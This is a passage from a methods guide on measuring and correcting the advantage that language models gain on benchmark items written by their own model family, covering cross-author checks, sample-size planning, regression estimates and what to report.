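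Testing C as well provides a partial check. With *N* authors who all take every test, there are *N*² scores and 3*N* − 1 unknowns: *N* − 1 differences in ability, *N* test difficulties and *N* advantages. Two authors give four scores for five unknowns, while three give nine scores for eight, which leaves one equation to spare. Suppose the scores are:

| | A's test | B's test | C's test |
|---|---|---|---|
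| Model A | 84 | 70 | 81 |
| Model B | 76 | 72 | 76 |
| Model C | 79 | 68 | 85 |

If only the model that wrote a test gains an advantage on it, two sums of scores must be equal, apart from random error. The first adds A's score on B's test, B's on C's and C's on A's (70 + 76 + 79). The second adds A's score on C's test, C's on B's and B's on A's (81 + 68 + 76). Both sums are 225, so the table is consistent with this assumption.

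But the check would also pass if A and C were related models and each gained 2 points on the other's test, because both sums would rise by 2 points. It can expose a one-sided bias, but it misses a mutual bias of equal size. The builder therefore has to choose a third author that is not related to A or B, preferably from a developer whose models have not trained on the outputs of either.

A model that wrote neither test can serve the same purpose, so a third test isn't needed. If such a model scores 11 points higher on A's test than on B's, A's test is 11 points easier. A scores 14 points higher on its own test than on B's, so its advantage is 3 points. B scores 4 points lower on its own test than on A's, but its test is 11 points harder, so its advantage is 7 points. Tang and colleagues had nineteen such models in their source swap. This method assumes that the extra models gain equally from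 both tests, so they should come from several developers.

The models that write the tests should also work from the same briefs. Bommarito gave fifteen models identical specifications of subject, genre, audience and length, so differences between their documents came from the writing, not the assignment. In a benchmark, shared briefs should make the tests more similar in difficulty.

### Calculate how many items to write

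The combined advantage *h*_A + *h*_B is A's lead on its own items minus its lead on B's items. To plan for this advantage, a builder needs to know how much that difference would vary by chance.

At 80 percent accuracy, the variance of one right-or-wrong result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If A's and B's results on the same item have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of A's result minus B's is

0.16 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.16.

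With *n* items from each author, the variance of the combined advantage is 0.16/*n* + 0.16/*n* = 0.32/*n*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning comparisons between two models. Applied here, it becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.32 / δ²,

where δ is the combined advantage to detect. The value 1.96 allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For an advantage of 5 points, δ is 0.05 and *n* is about 1,000 items per author. The table shows how the requirement changes, with rounded numbers of items per author.

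| Combined advantage | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 350 | 250 | 150 |
| 5 points | 1,400 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 2 points | 8,800 | 6,300 | 3,800 |

Detecting a 5-point difference in ability between A and B would take about 500 items on one test. Measuring the bias takes four times as many, about 2,000 in total, because it compares two such differences. At 24 cents an item, the cost of the personal finance questions in the first section, those items would come to about $480 before any human checking.

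With a neutral third author, 1,000 items per author can also detect a 5-point advantage for A alone. If a combined advantage of 5 points consists of 2.5 points for each model, detecting either one separately takes about 4,000 items per author. Comparing A with the average of nine unrelated models instead of with B alone reduces the items per author needed to detect a 5-point advantage from 1,000 to about 560, if all the correlations between models are 0.5.

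*UniCode* (2025), a coding benchmark written by o4-mini, had DeepSeek-R1 write 104 more problems and found no significant self-preference among six models. Under the assumptions above, 104 problems give less than an 80 percent chance of detecting a combined advantage below 11 points, however many problems o4-mini wrote. The team still made a version written by five models, which dilutes any remaining advantage.

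Asking a model each question several times can reduce the number of extra questions a benchmark needs. In one of Miller's examples, which had 198 questions, collecting ten answers to each reduced the smallest difference the test could reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that random variation in a model's answers usually exceeds the variation from the choice of questions, which makes repetition worthwhile. Repetition adds little when a model answers the same way every time, as the models in *SemVerBench* nearly did.

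Questions about the same document add less information than independent ones, because a model that misreads the document may get them all wrong. On the reading test DROP, accounting for this tripled the standard error of a model's score, and bringing the error back down would take about nine times as many questions. Comparing models on the same questions may cancel part of this effect, but it is still better to spread the questions across many documents, with only a few on each.

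### Estimate the bias with a regression

Once every model has answered every item, a logistic regression like the one in *DevBench* can use all the results at once. Here a single term for each item replaces that study's terms for the writer's family, language, task type and length:

log-odds of a correct answer = model + item + *h* (if the model's own family wrote the item)

The model term accounts for each model's overall ability. The item term accounts for everything that makes a question easier or harder for all the models, including an author's tendency to write easy questions. *h* then measures the extra success models have on items from their own family.

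Log-odds also handle scores near 100 percent better than subtraction does. An *h* of 0.35 raises a model's score from 80 to 85 percent, but only from 95 to about 96.4 percent.

When a benchmark has thousands of items but few models are tested on it, separate estimates of each item's difficulty are unreliable. A mixed model treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, recommends considering such models for benchmark results in general. It also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. A claim that a model will also gain from the next test it writes concerns the wider range, so its margin of error must account for the choice of items.

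A mixed model should include a term for each author. Without these terms, the estimate of *h* could include part of the difference in difficulty between authors.

Each family should have its own *h* where the data allow it. *Agent Island* (2026) measured how much models in multiplayer games preferred finalists from their own developer. A single shared term put the preference at 8.3 percentage points. Separate terms put it at 15.7 for OpenAI, 10.4 for Google and 3.7 for Anthropic, though only the OpenAI estimate was statistically significant. Correcting every family by 8.3 points would have left OpenAI with much of its advantage and probably penalised Anthropic.

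The regression requires the same comparisons as the algebra. If A and B are the only authors and the only evaluated models, the regression cannot estimate their advantages separately.

### Decide what to publish

The builder can now compare the possible bias with the gaps between models' scores. Suppose a model wrote a third of the items, and the 95 percent interval for its advantage on those items runs from 0 to 6 points. Its overall score could be up to 2 points too high, so a lead of 1.5 points over a model that wrote nothing should count as a tie.

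An estimate of source-model bias near zero is reassuring only if its uncertainty interval is narrow. An unchanged ranking is even weaker evidence, because the gaps between models can change while their order stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first in both versions of Shin and colleagues' role conflicts, but its lead over GPT-4.1 grew by 6 points.

If the bias is large enough to matter, the regression's model terms give a corrected ranking, because they exclude the own-family advantage. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, applies this correction to grading. In its regression, judges were somewhat more lenient towards responses from their own model family, and it uses the terms for the responding models as adjusted estimates of quality.

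A simpler correction is to compare each pair of models only on items that neither model's family wrote. Removing similar texts is less dependable, because Xu and colleagues found that it only partly reduced the bias.

Readers can judge these choices only if the benchmark's documentation includes:

- the source models, with exact versions and the number of items each one wrote
- the models used as filters, the rule for dropping items, and the share of each author's items that survived
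- who or what wrote the answer key, and the error rate that human checks found
- the judge, its version and its relation to the evaluated models
- the full ranking and a second one with own-family items removed, as Kamiński and colleagues published
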